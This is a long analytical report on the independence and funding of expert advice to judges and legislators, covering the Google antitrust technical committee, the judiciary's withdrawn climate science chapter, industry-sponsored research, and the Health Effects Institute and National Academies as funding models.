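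The committee's most important work concerned communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange messages with servers. Microsoft had to license these protocols so that rivals' servers could work with Windows, but the decree did not define how accurate Microsoft's documentation had to be. The committee's engineers tried to build working software from the documentation and logged the errors they found. They sorted the errors by seriousness, and Microsoft had target times for fixing them, 60 days for the worst. The parties then reported the number of open errors to the judge, who could follow it from one report to the next without an engineering background.

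By 2006 Microsoft was so far behind on the documentation that it agreed to rewrite it and accept two more years of supervision of that work. The decree, due to end in 2007, lasted until May 2011.

The committee helped make Microsoft comply with the decree, but compliance did not necessarily restore competition, and Windows still dominated desktop computers when the decree ended. Arnao and colleagues' praise also deserves some skepticism, because the contributors to their blueprint include people from DuckDuckGo, a search engine, and adMarketplace, a search advertising firm, which could both gain from a strong committee in the Google case.

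### Who serves on the Google committee

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. In his remedies decision a year later, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals and to supply them with search results and ads. Those rivals could include AI companies, because his judgment counts makers of general-purpose chatbots as Google's competitors.

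Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), a five-person technical committee recommends security standards for rivals that want Google's data, audits those rivals, helps draft the licences and investigates complaints. It can interview Google's staff, inspect documents and systems, and study source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. The committee only advises: the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a large group of states) choose whether to enforce the judgment, Google can object to the committee's recommendations, and the judge rules on disputes.

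| | Microsoft committee | Google committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Required expertise | Software design and programming | A mix of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security |
| Who chooses them | The plaintiffs and Microsoft choose one each; those two choose the third | The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each; those three choose two more |
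| Ban on working for the company or its competitors before joining | One year | Six months |
| Same ban after leaving | Two years | One year |
| Term | 30 months, renewable | 36 months for the first three and 30 for the other two, renewable |
| Can its findings serve as evidence? | No | Yes, but only to enforce this judgment |

Shorter bans make recruitment easier in a field where many specialists work for Google or a competitor, but they also offer less protection. The change to the evidence rule strengthens the committee because the plaintiffs can present its findings to the judge without repeating the investigation.

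Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* gives the members' backgrounds. The Justice Department chose the chair, Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive. The Colorado group chose Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive, and Google chose John Abowd, an economics professor at Cornell. In May 2026 Mehta approved the two members these three had selected, Dirk Bergemann and CJ Saretto. Bergemann, a Yale professor of economics and computer science, studies online advertising auctions and markets for data. Saretto is chief technology officer of Axiom, a legal services company, and the Justice Department described him as an expert in AI and information retrieval.

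Savage and Saretto used to work for Microsoft, whose Bing search engine competes with Google. Saretto left in 2015, so the six-month limit did not exclude him, and Google did not oppose his appointment.

### Disputes over pay and information

The first three members were appointed on 21 January 2026 but did not start work until 30 March, because they, Google and the plaintiffs were still negotiating terms. PYMNTS reported that the plaintiffs wanted full-time members paid about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives, and that Google disagreed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work*, Google reportedly pressed for lower pay and suggested part-time roles. Part-time members would have needed other income, and the judgment rules out the obvious sources, Google and its competitors.

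According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the committee's members set up a company to employ staff, sent Google their first invoices on 8 April and were paid by 28 April. They also asked Google for information about security standards, but had received none a month later. Google sent a draft agreement on access to source code in mid-April, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it in May. The plaintiffs are Google's opponents in court, so their account may leave out Google's reasons. Still, Mehta had set a six-year term expecting the committee to need a year to get going, so slow answers can use up time meant for supervision.

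The sharpest dispute was over how much Google may know about the committee's work. Rivals that want Google's data have to give the committee their business plans, and some will bring it complaints. Google wanted its lawyers to see every third-party document the committee had considered as soon as the committee made a recommendation. It argued that it could not otherwise defend itself against recommendations affecting the core of its business. DuckDuckGo's chief business officer objected that this would give Google "a seat at the table" and show it rivals' future plans.

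In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, Mehta mostly sided with the plaintiffs. Google gets each recommendation, the basis for it and the third-party information that the committee relied on for its main points, and can ask for more. Mehta feared that wider access would deter rivals from talking to the committee. The Colorado group wanted to keep rivals' plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless he ordered disclosure, but he let Google seek a plan if it believes in good faith that it needs one to decide whether to object. A month later, according to May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026), Mehta said Google deserved some additional information about the committee.

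Members also wanted to know where they could work after serving. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August, the two sides proposed a list of companies that count as competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI. The ban on working for competitors covers staff as well as members, so an AI engineer who joined the committee for one short project could not work for most leading developers for a year without the judge's permission.

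### The position in late 2026

Both sides have appealed. In May Mehta refused to pause the remedies, because rivals were still months from receiving any data and Google could not yet show irreparable harm. He required 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask for a pause again. The plaintiffs expected the first access in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest.

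In October the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins, the committee will have no judgment to supervise. The states want a tougher remedy that would ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

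Google and the enforcers still disagree about what Mehta ordered. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accused the enforcers of seeking measures beyond his remedies. The Google committee has a budget, staff and legal powers, but it has not yet had to judge whether Google shares its data properly.

### Why the company can pay

The company should fund the technical committee, rather than taxpayers, because it broke the law and the cost of monitoring it is small relative to its revenue. But payment is dangerous when the payer can change it in response to the advice. A client can hire an agreeable adviser, cut the fee of a difficult one, or promise more work later. The Google judgment removes most of these options.

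Google chose only one of the five committee members and could object to the others only if they failed the eligibility rules. During a term, only the judge can remove a member. If Google does not pay promptly, it violates the judgment and risks sanctions. It can challenge a bill, but it must put the disputed money in escrow and prove that the bill is unreasonable. Google usually has to cover the committee's legal costs for the dispute, even if Google wins.

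The judgment sets the committee's duties, so Google cannot narrow them by contract, as a developer can when it hires an evaluator. Confidentiality rules give Google less reason to withhold its code and stop members from using what they learn to help a rival. The bans on later employment keep members from taking a job at Google, the most valuable reward it could offer, at least for a year. The bans also cover competitors, since a rival might want to reward a member who had been hard on Google.

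### Where it could fail

Google can decide whether to seek another term for the member it chose. Google, the Justice Department and the Colorado group each have "sole discretion" to replace their own member. A member who wants to stay therefore has some reason to please whoever picked him. The experiment with forensic psychologists suggests that experts' judgement can shift towards the side that hired them even without such an incentive. Having those three members choose the other two reduces the problem, but giving every member a single long term would remove the incentive.

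The committee is much less independent of the government. The plaintiffs approve its budget, staff and security standards, and receive its reports. If an administration lost interest in the case, the Justice Department could ignore the committee's warnings and eventually replace the chair. The states offer some protection, because they also receive the reports and can seek enforcement themselves after consulting the Justice Department.

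A company can also comply slowly or badly. Arnao and colleagues warn that large technology firms often claim they "do not keep this data" when the data might show a violation. They want Google's compliance officer to report figures, such as how long rivals wait for access, every 60 or 90 days, and they want the technical committee to test Google's systems before rivals depend on them. If Google causes delays, the committee should document the damage so that the plaintiffs can ask for a longer term, much as happened with Microsoft. They also recommend a predictable annual budget, because a committee that needs approval for each investigation cannot react quickly.

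The committee relies on rivals to report problems it cannot see from inside Google, but those rivals may fear retaliation. Mehta refused to include a rule against retaliation because he found the proposed wording too vague (Picker 2025, *Antitrust*, a set of edited cases). The committee can keep a complainant's name from Google, but there are so few search companies that Google could often guess who had complained.

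Secrecy also makes the committee's work hard to judge from outside the court. Members may not make public statements about their work, and their reports are confidential. The court can find the arrangement credible because the judge can question the committee through the parties and test its findings in a dispute, but legislators and the public mostly see the filings that the two sides choose to make. A congressional aide who wanted to know how Google's ranking or AI systems work could not ask the outsiders who have read the code.

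## Why was a chapter withdrawn from the science manual for judges?

The experts who read Google's code must keep it confidential, but federal judges also have a source of technical help that anyone can read. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* covers subjects such as epidemiology and DNA identification. The fourth edition, published on 31 December 2025, was the first with chapters on AI and climate science. The judiciary's own publisher removed the climate science chapter five weeks later.

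### Two publishers

In 1990 an expert committee on the federal courts recommended giving judges better guidance on science and suggested a manual. The courts' own Federal Judicial Center published the first edition in 1994, a year after the *Daubert* ruling. Since the third edition, in 2011, it has shared the work with the National Academies. This history comes from *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* by Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised attempts to link particular disasters to climate change.

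A committee of judges and scientists oversaw the fourth edition. The Academies invited authors, the committee discussed outlines, and the Center passed the committee's decisions to the authors. Peer reviewers, some anonymous, then commented on the drafts.

Judges don't have to follow the manual, but they and their law clerks can use it to learn a field's vocabulary and work out what to ask an expert, and can cite it in rulings on whether to admit testimony. The news organisation ProPublica describes it as among the guides judges trust most, largely because the judicial branch endorses it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the foreword to the new edition, but she told legislators in July 2026 that she had not read the climate chapter. Judges who rely on the manual are trusting the process behind it, since nobody can cross-examine a chapter as they could an expert witness.

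### The AI chapter

The AI chapter comes directly before the climate chapter in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). Its authors are James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, and Laurie Hobart. Both teach at Syracuse University and had helped write an introduction to AI that the Center published for federal judges in 2023. The AI chapter covers similar topics, including how AI systems learn from data, why their output can be biased or wrong, and what a judge might ask before relying on it.

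Two lawyers wrote the AI chapter, which suits a book for judges. Unlike an engineer at an AI company, they have no salary from a developer at stake, but they depend more on reviewers to catch technical mistakes. The Academies say every chapter went through the same procedures, so any weakness in the review of the climate chapter could have affected the AI chapter too.

The climate chapter took three years from invitation to publication. If an AI chapter took as long, parts of it would be out of date when it was published. The previous edition of the manual stayed in use for more than 14 years.

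### From publication to withdrawal

The climate chapter ran to more than 90 pages. Besides the basic science, it covered attribution, which estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular flood or heatwave and how much particular sources contributed to climate change. Attribution matters in nearly two dozen lawsuits that could cost oil and gas companies billions of dollars. The Supreme Court had scheduled a case challenging those lawsuits for October 2026.

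On 29 January 2026, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Center to "immediately withdraw" the chapter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). Four days later, 22 of them urged the House and Senate judiciary committees to investigate the Center and possibly cut off its funding. They called the manual "tainted by biased authors, reviewers, and sources involved in ongoing litigation".

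Judge Robin Rosenberg, the Center's director, replied to West Virginia's attorney general, John McCuskey, on 6 February. In a single sentence, which Fox News quoted, she wrote that the Center had omitted the chapter "in response to your letter".

The Academies left the chapter on their own website. On 19 February the Attorneys General of 21 States (2026) asked them to remove it as well. The Academies refused, writing that they had used the same procedures for the climate chapter as for the others and had developed those procedures jointly with the Center (quoted in *National Academies of Sciences says no to demands it remove climate info*). Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, disputed that the chapter was biased, according to the House Oversight Committee (2026).

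The chapter's opponents then targeted the publishers' federal funding. In March a group of Republican attorneys general asked the Trump administration to revoke both publishers' federal grants. In April Senator Ted Cruz and three Republican colleagues called the Center's public funding "difficult to justify", according to E&E News' *GOP senators take aim at federal court system's research arm*. In May House Republicans asked the administration to consider barring the Academies from all federal funding. In July President Trump said on social media that he was ordering contract and grant officials to look at the Academies' funding.

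On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of the Academy's own procedures and stressed that the review was "not about the validity of climate science". Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026) reported that the review should finish by the fall and that the Academies had not named the reviewers. The Academies do not appear to have published a result by early December.

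The Academies may have acted because of the President's threat, but they also had a new president, Neil Shubin, and had spent months answering questions about how the chapter came about. Their statement does not mention the threat.

### The lawyer who stayed "behind the scenes"

On 30 September the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published a report on efforts to influence judges, with emails about the chapter. Pielke (2026) quotes them in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*. The emails he quotes are damaging, but his account may leave out messages that would help the other side, because the staff chose which emails to release and he had alleged in March that the chapter had ghost authors.

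On 29 December 2022 a senior adviser at the Academies invited Michael Burger to write the chapter. Burger directs the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University and is affiliated with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. The adviser told him that much of the material was already in a 2020 law review article that Burger had led. Burger accepted and recommended two co-authors of that article, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, to write the chapter with him.

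Burger disclosed his work on the lawsuits. On 6 March 2023 the Federal Judicial Center's research director, Beth Wiggins, wrote that the overseeing committee appreciated his candour but had decided it "would be inadvisable for Mike to author it". She asked Wentz and Horton to continue. She said the committee also wanted the chapter to show how hard it is to attribute climate change and its effects to specific sources, and had warned that bias towards a legal position might appear there.

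The safeguards had worked up to this point. But after Burger agreed not to be an author, he kept contributing to the drafts, in his words "behind the scenes". The published chapter included a note thanking him, with no mention that the committee had excluded him as an author. The attorneys general soon found the note.

The chapter also contained Burger's work. Pielke used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the chapter with the 2020 article and found that matching or lightly reworded passages made up 41–48% of the sections on attribution methods and extreme events. He calls this ghost authorship, but the evidence for that charge is mixed. Wentz and Horton had co-written the article, and a footnote explained that they had adapted and sometimes excerpted "the authors' prior publications". Authors often reuse their own work in a reference book.

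The overlap matters more because the committee had excluded Burger on the grounds that his involvement might make the chapter look less objective. The chapter still drew heavily on an article he had led, so removing his name would have removed only part of his influence, even if he had never seen a draft. Pielke thinks it is unclear whether the Center knew that the Academies had suggested using the article.

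### The authors' defence

Wentz and Horton published a ten-page reply to their critics in February. In Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*, they argued that overwhelming evidence shows humans have warmed the climate, and that it would be unethical to suppress science because some litigants find it inconvenient. Wentz told ProPublica that she had never been a witness or lawyer in a climate case, and that in the major lawsuits she knew of, the dispute was over the companies' responsibility for warming, not the science.

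Her first point separates her from Burger, who had a direct stake in the lawsuits. But she is a fellow at the centre he directs, and Pielke reports that foundations have paid that centre to support climate litigation, so she has a professional stake, though a weaker one than his. Her second point defends the chapter's basic science well, but its sections on attribution less well. Plaintiffs need attribution to connect a company's emissions to damage in a particular place, and the committee had asked the authors to be careful about it.

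Brenda Eskenazi of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the epidemiology chapter, argued that reviewers would have called out any bias. House Republicans replied that the withdrawn chapter had lacked a fully independent review by scientists with differing views. An error that Pielke found by comparing the chapter with the IPCC report it quoted suggests that the review was less thorough than Eskenazi thought. The chapter said that confidence in attributing extreme events had grown, and quoted the IPCC's reasons. But the IPCC gave those reasons for growing confidence "about past and future changes in weather and climate extremes". Scientists can be confident that heatwaves are becoming more common without being as confident about what caused a particular heatwave.

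The mistake favours plaintiffs, but an editor could have corrected it in a sentence. Most of the chapter stayed close to the IPCC's conclusions and acknowledged uncertainty in some areas. Removing all of it deprived judges of material that the parties in the main lawsuits do not dispute. In an open letter, some of the manual's other authors called the campaign a political attack. Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress asked the Center to restore the chapter. They objected to "partisan actors" deciding what counts as reliable information.

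The attorneys general who complained had a stake in the matter, since many Republican attorneys general have supported efforts to get the climate lawsuits dismissed. They were right about Burger's connection to the chapter, but that did not justify removing the basic science, and there is good evidence that politicians suppressed sound science in that part of the chapter. The Center did have a reason to reopen the attribution sections.

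### Two separate failures

The publishers failed to enforce an exclusion that would have protected the manual from advocates with a stake in the lawsuits. The Center then withdrew a chapter without giving reasons, a failure that could have happened without the first. Giving reasons would have protected the manual from government pressure.

The committee's decision, as Pielke quotes it, was about who would be an author and left unclear whether Burger could comment on drafts or supply earlier text. A recusal that covers only authorship is easy to get around, even in good faith. The committee could have told Burger and the authors that it also covered drafting and editing, then asked the authors to list everyone who had worked on the text.

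The Center had known about Burger's conflict of interest since 2023. When the attorneys general complained, it could have announced that a lawyer it had excluded seemed to have helped with the chapter and that it was checking the text. Instead, Rosenberg gave no reason. Both sides of the dispute noticed. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2026) complained that she had offered no further explanation, and Senator Ted Cruz's office (2026) remarked that the removal came "without explanation". Without reasons, nobody outside the Center can tell whether it found a serious fault or gave in to pressure.

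The Academies gave a reason in August, weeks after a threat to their funding and after months of defending the chapter. If they had announced a review in February, when the attorneys general first wrote to them, it would have looked much less like a concession.

A recusal could easily go unenforced in an AI chapter. Suppose the committee excludes a computer scientist because she is an expert witness for writers suing a developer over its training data. Her co-authors stay and reuse a paper they wrote with her on how much text a model memorises, a central question in the lawsuits. If the developer's lawyers later found her name in a footnote, they could attack every ruling that cited the chapter. Plaintiffs could object in the same way if the excluded expert had worked for the developer. Publishing reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, as the IPCC does, would make such involvement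 easier to spot before a judge relied on the text.

The unexplained withdrawal is probably the greater danger for AI. An AI chapter will always be partly out of date, so critics will always have a fair complaint. The Center removed more than 90 pages eight days after a letter from state officials, and has not published a standard that would make the next removal harder. Officials friendly to AI developers, or officials suing them, could try the same with the AI chapter. If they succeeded, the judge in the chatbot lawsuit would lose the manual's guidance on AI while Rule 707 is still years away.

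The Center could reduce this risk by publishing each complaint, asking outside experts to examine the disputed passages, and then correcting or marking them while the rest of the chapter stays available. It should also say who made each decision and why. The IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting errors after its mistake about Himalayan glaciers, and such a protocol can also work for a reference book.

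### Seminars that somebody else pays for

Congressional Republicans treat the chapter as part of a wider campaign to influence judges, mainly through seminars. The Environmental Law Institute, a research and education group, runs the Climate Judiciary Project, which teaches judges about climate science. The project's first seminar took place at the Sabin Center in June 2019, and the Federal Judicial Center emailed the invitation, according to a House Judiciary Committee letter (2026).

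The institute presents its courses as neutral. In *A Climate of Bias* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee's notice for a hearing on 19 November, Republicans charged that the project had targeted judges likely to hear climate cases and taught contested attribution science as settled. They also said it had no conflict-of-interest policy to keep climate litigators out. One of the two listed witnesses was McCuskey, whose letter had led to the chapter's removal. The subcommittee that held the hearing also handles AI.

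One critic of the seminars, the American Energy Institute, is a think tank that supports fossil fuels. It published a report accusing the project of bias. According to The Daily Climate's *Leonard Leo's group criticizes efforts to educate judges on climate issues*, the report was edited and promoted by a public relations firm chaired by Leonard Leo, who helped shape the conservative federal judiciary. In *Fossil fuel industry engaged in 'judicial influence,' climate lawyers tell Republicans*, Clark (2026) reports that a law firm pointed out that oil and gas lawyers sit on the Environmental Law Institute's board and help it raise money. That makes it harder to describe the institute simply as a front for plaintiffs, though it does not show that the course material was balanced.

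Business interests have paid for judges' education for much longer. From 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne ran two-week economics courses for federal judges, with money from corporations and conservative foundations. Almost half of federal judges eventually attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares judges' decisions before and after the course. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer prison sentences. Judges chose whether to go, so the comparison is less secure than a random experiment, but it is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for the climate seminars.

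The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, has regulated such events since 2007. If a judge accepts travel or lodging above a set value, the organiser must first disclose who funds the programme, and the judge must report having attended. In a January 2026 letter, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) complained that these rules mostly concern perks. The Conference itself had warned that influence could also come through "program content" and contact with "those who litigate before them". The committee has a point, whatever its motive, because a judge who pays for her own hotel can still hear only one side.

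Judges will need to learn about AI, and the Center's own materials cannot cover everything. An AI developer could host a course for them on its campus, with engineers and demonstrations, and a foundation worried about AI risk could offer its own course. Under the present rules, either would have to name its funders, but neither would have to publish its slides or invite teachers who disagree with it.

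## Does it matter who pays for the advice?

Whoever pays for expert advice to judges or legislators can affect it by influencing what the experts conclude or by cutting off the money. A body whose findings are left alone can still lose its funding. Congress, for example, mostly left OTA's findings alone for two decades and then closed the office.

### Who can cut off the money

| Source of money | Example | Who can threaten it |
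|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | OTA, GAO | Either chamber of the legislature, every year |
| Ministry budget | Britain's AI Security Institute | The minister, or the next government |
| Voluntary trust fund | The IPCC | Large donors, by paying less |
| Levy or user fee | Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, a regulator | The legislature, by repealing it; the payers, if they help to set it |
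| Shared public and industry funding | The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | Either side, by leaving |
| Philanthropy | Part of the UN panel's funding | The donor, when a grant ends |

Levies seldom fund advisory bodies, though Google's compulsory payments for its technical committee are similar. A company that dislikes a finding cannot stop paying a levy, but it can press for better terms. For example, Congress has to renew every five years the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, and the FDA negotiates with the industry before each renewal.

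Whoever appoints an unpaid adviser can still dismiss them. The US government has long recruited experts to volunteer on its science committees, and Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that it has dismissed hundreds of them since President Trump returned to office.

### What sponsors do to research

The best evidence that sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research, published the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. It drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

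Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would find the same. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

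The reviewers also checked the studies for common design flaws. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them and reported outcomes about as soundly as other studies did. They were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

Some of the gap may be innocent, since a company that knows its drugs well can pay for trials of the ones most likely to succeed. Some of it probably comes from the choice, made before a trial begins, of what to compare the drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Researchers can run such a trial honestly without showing doctors whether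 the drug is better than a rival company's. An AI developer that pays for a safety test could influence the result in the same way, by choosing which dangers to test for and which older model to use as the comparison.

Adding a second funder may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and 80% is still high.

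Industry-sponsored studies can reach more favourable conclusions without reporting larger effects. In animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The numbers are small, but they fit Cochrane's finding that sponsored authors' conclusions go further than their data. A reader who can check only a study's summary has more reason to worry about overstated conclusions than about faked numbers.

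### How the tobacco companies used research

American tobacco companies set up a research fund in 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer. The fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. A board of outside scientists awarded most of its grants, and many went to respectable work on the biology of cancer and other diseases. Much less went to studying how much harm cigarettes did, which was the question that mattered to the public. Industry lawyers picked some "special projects" themselves, partly to develop friendly expert witnesses. The companies closed the council as part of their 1998 settlement with the states.

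The council's outside scientists gave it credibility but could not make it independent of industry, because the companies had set its purpose and could point to its existence as proof that the science was still unsettled. Less sinister sponsors can also steer research through the topics they fund. Of the projects paid for by the food industry, 40% concerned lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food, according to the overview that described drug companies' choice of comparisons.

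Tobacco companies also ran studies directly. When the US workplace safety regulator proposed restricting smoking at work, the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds designed a study of secondhand smoke in 16 cities, and its own staff did the fieldwork and laboratory analysis. The study concluded that people breathed two to four times as much smoke at home as at work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reanalyzed the data and found that most of the "smoking workplaces" had restricted smoking. The published study did not disclose the company's full role.

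### An institute that carmakers and their regulator both fund

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has taken industry money since 1980 and has a much better reputation. It grew out of a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other and attacked each other's studies. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided to pay jointly for research that both sides could believe.

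By 1986 the EPA and 24 car and engine makers were sharing the cost of the Health Effects Institute, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), which reviewed the institute's controls and credibility at Congress's request. The EPA's share for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

The institute's president at the time, Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, explained how it keeps sponsors away from the findings:

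1. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both agree to the members of HEI's board.
2. The board appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors.
3. Sponsors help to set priorities in a five-year plan, but do not choose, oversee or review any study.
4. The Research Committee selects research teams by competition.
5. The Review Committee, which is separate, examines every team's results. HEI publishes them all, favourable or not, with the committee's commentary.

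HEI has the right to see the data behind every study it funds, and tries to make the data available to other researchers. It takes no position on policy. Its board worried that if HEI backed a rule, people would read its later results as a defence of that position.

Splitting the committees matters because the people who chose a study have a professional stake in its success. Some evidence suggests that the reviewers take their job seriously. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure*, which covers three large HEI studies of low levels of air pollution, reports that the reviewers praised the studies' size and statistics but pointed out limitations in their methods.

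The sponsors do influence which questions the Health Effects Institute (HEI) asks. *HEI Strategic Plan 2025–2030* (2025) records consultations on the plan with sponsors, other officials and companies, and non-governmental organisations. The tobacco council's agenda had no comparable check. A carmaker that wanted HEI to study only harmless subjects would have to persuade the EPA, which pays about as much as the companies do.

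### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's hardest test began with research done by others. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage in Wisconsin. They blamed mainly fine particles, such as soot. A larger study of about half a million American Cancer Society volunteers also linked fine particles to earlier death. The EPA relied on both studies, among others, when it set the first limits on these particles in 1997.

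Manufacturers, power companies and others faced large costs, which their spokesmen estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars. Industry groups, members of Congress and some governors demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012), its researchers also feared what a hostile group would do with the files. The EPA then gave in to pressure from Congress and urged Harvard to release the data. Harvard instead offered the data to HEI, and the Cancer Society agreed to a similar arrangement.

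HEI held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team first compared a sample of about 250 of the original records with the file Harvard had analysed. It found two wrong dates of death and two wrong causes of death. It also found a programming error that had left out about 1% of the time Harvard had followed people. Correcting the error added 14 deaths to the analysis but did not change the conclusions. The team also reproduced the 26% figure.

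The team then tested more than 30 other possible explanations, from altitude to health services, and the link between pollution and deaths held up, according to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*. The team also found that pollution seemed to affect better-educated people less, and that sulphur dioxide, a gas, was associated with deaths too, so fine particles might not be the only cause.

### Why both sides accepted HEI as referee

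The EPA, industry and non-governmental organisations had all asked for an independent reanalysis, so nobody could easily complain that opponents had imposed it. Both sides paid HEI, the institute that organised it. Outside analysts had the original records and published the mistakes they found. HEI also had the critics' questions tested against the data without giving the critics the participants' names.

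There is less evidence that industry accepted the *result*. When HEI published the reanalysis in 2000, the American Lung Association said it vindicated the EPA, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. The president of the Engine Manufacturers Association, whose members help pay for HEI, had not read it. He said there was "certainly" some connection but wanted to know whether pollution below some level was harmless. Trucking companies kept fighting the limits in court, but by the time their case reached the Supreme Court, it was about whether the EPA had to consider costs and how much power Congress could give it. The court ruled for the EPA on both points in 2001.

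One sign of HEI's value is the dispute that arose over a study for which only one side funded the reanalysis. The study, of miners, later linked diesel exhaust to lung cancer, and a group funded by the mining industry spent years in court and in Congress trying to get its data and delay its publication. Industry then sponsored *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*, which acknowledges that people might accuse its sponsors of influencing it. Whatever the quality of its statistics, the reanalysis started with a legitimacy problem that Krewski's team did not have.

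HEI's critics have reasonable complaints. John Graham, a Harvard risk expert who later oversaw regulation for the George W. Bush White House, approved of giving the data to HEI but thought research behind multibillion-dollar decisions should be open to everyone. When a referee reviews confidential data, the public has to trust its findings without being able to check them. Politicians kept making Graham's argument for another two decades, and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies with closed data, but a court struck it down within weeks.

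The reanalysis was also slow. It took three years, and the EPA issued the limits in the first year. Because the team used Harvard's participants and pollution readings, it could confirm the original calculations more firmly than it could prove that particles caused the deaths.

An AI version of HEI would lack some of its advantages. The Clean Air Act required carmakers to investigate their emissions, which gave them a reason to share the cost of research that regulators would believe. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than there were vehicle makers, so each would have more weight among the sponsors. But HEI has had to cope with funders who disliked each other, and AI developers and their regulators may soon dislike each other too.

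HEI is also vulnerable to government decisions. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development first among the institute's public funders, and in 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing that office. In its report for that year, the institute thanked its sponsors in government and industry for their "sustained support", so its funding had evidently not stopped.

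### The National Academies' main customer

Federal agencies pay for most of the National Academies' studies, usually one contract at a time, even though the Academies are private bodies and so may appear independent of government. In its 2024 tax filing, the National Academy of Sciences reported spending $191.8 million on work under federal contracts and grants, and $100.1 million on other studies and projects. By that measure, the government funded about two-thirds of the work.

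An agency can therefore punish the Academies without a vote in Congress, by ending a contract or declining to sign the next one. In 2025 the Academies lost more than 50 federal contracts, cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000, and merged five divisions into two centres with fewer boards and committees, according to *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026). In May 2025 Chiang, writing for the trade site GeneOnline, put the value of the lost contracts at $40 million.

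The administration was only partly responsible for this. The Academies had run deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023 (Wadman 2025, *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*), so they would probably have had to shrink anyway.

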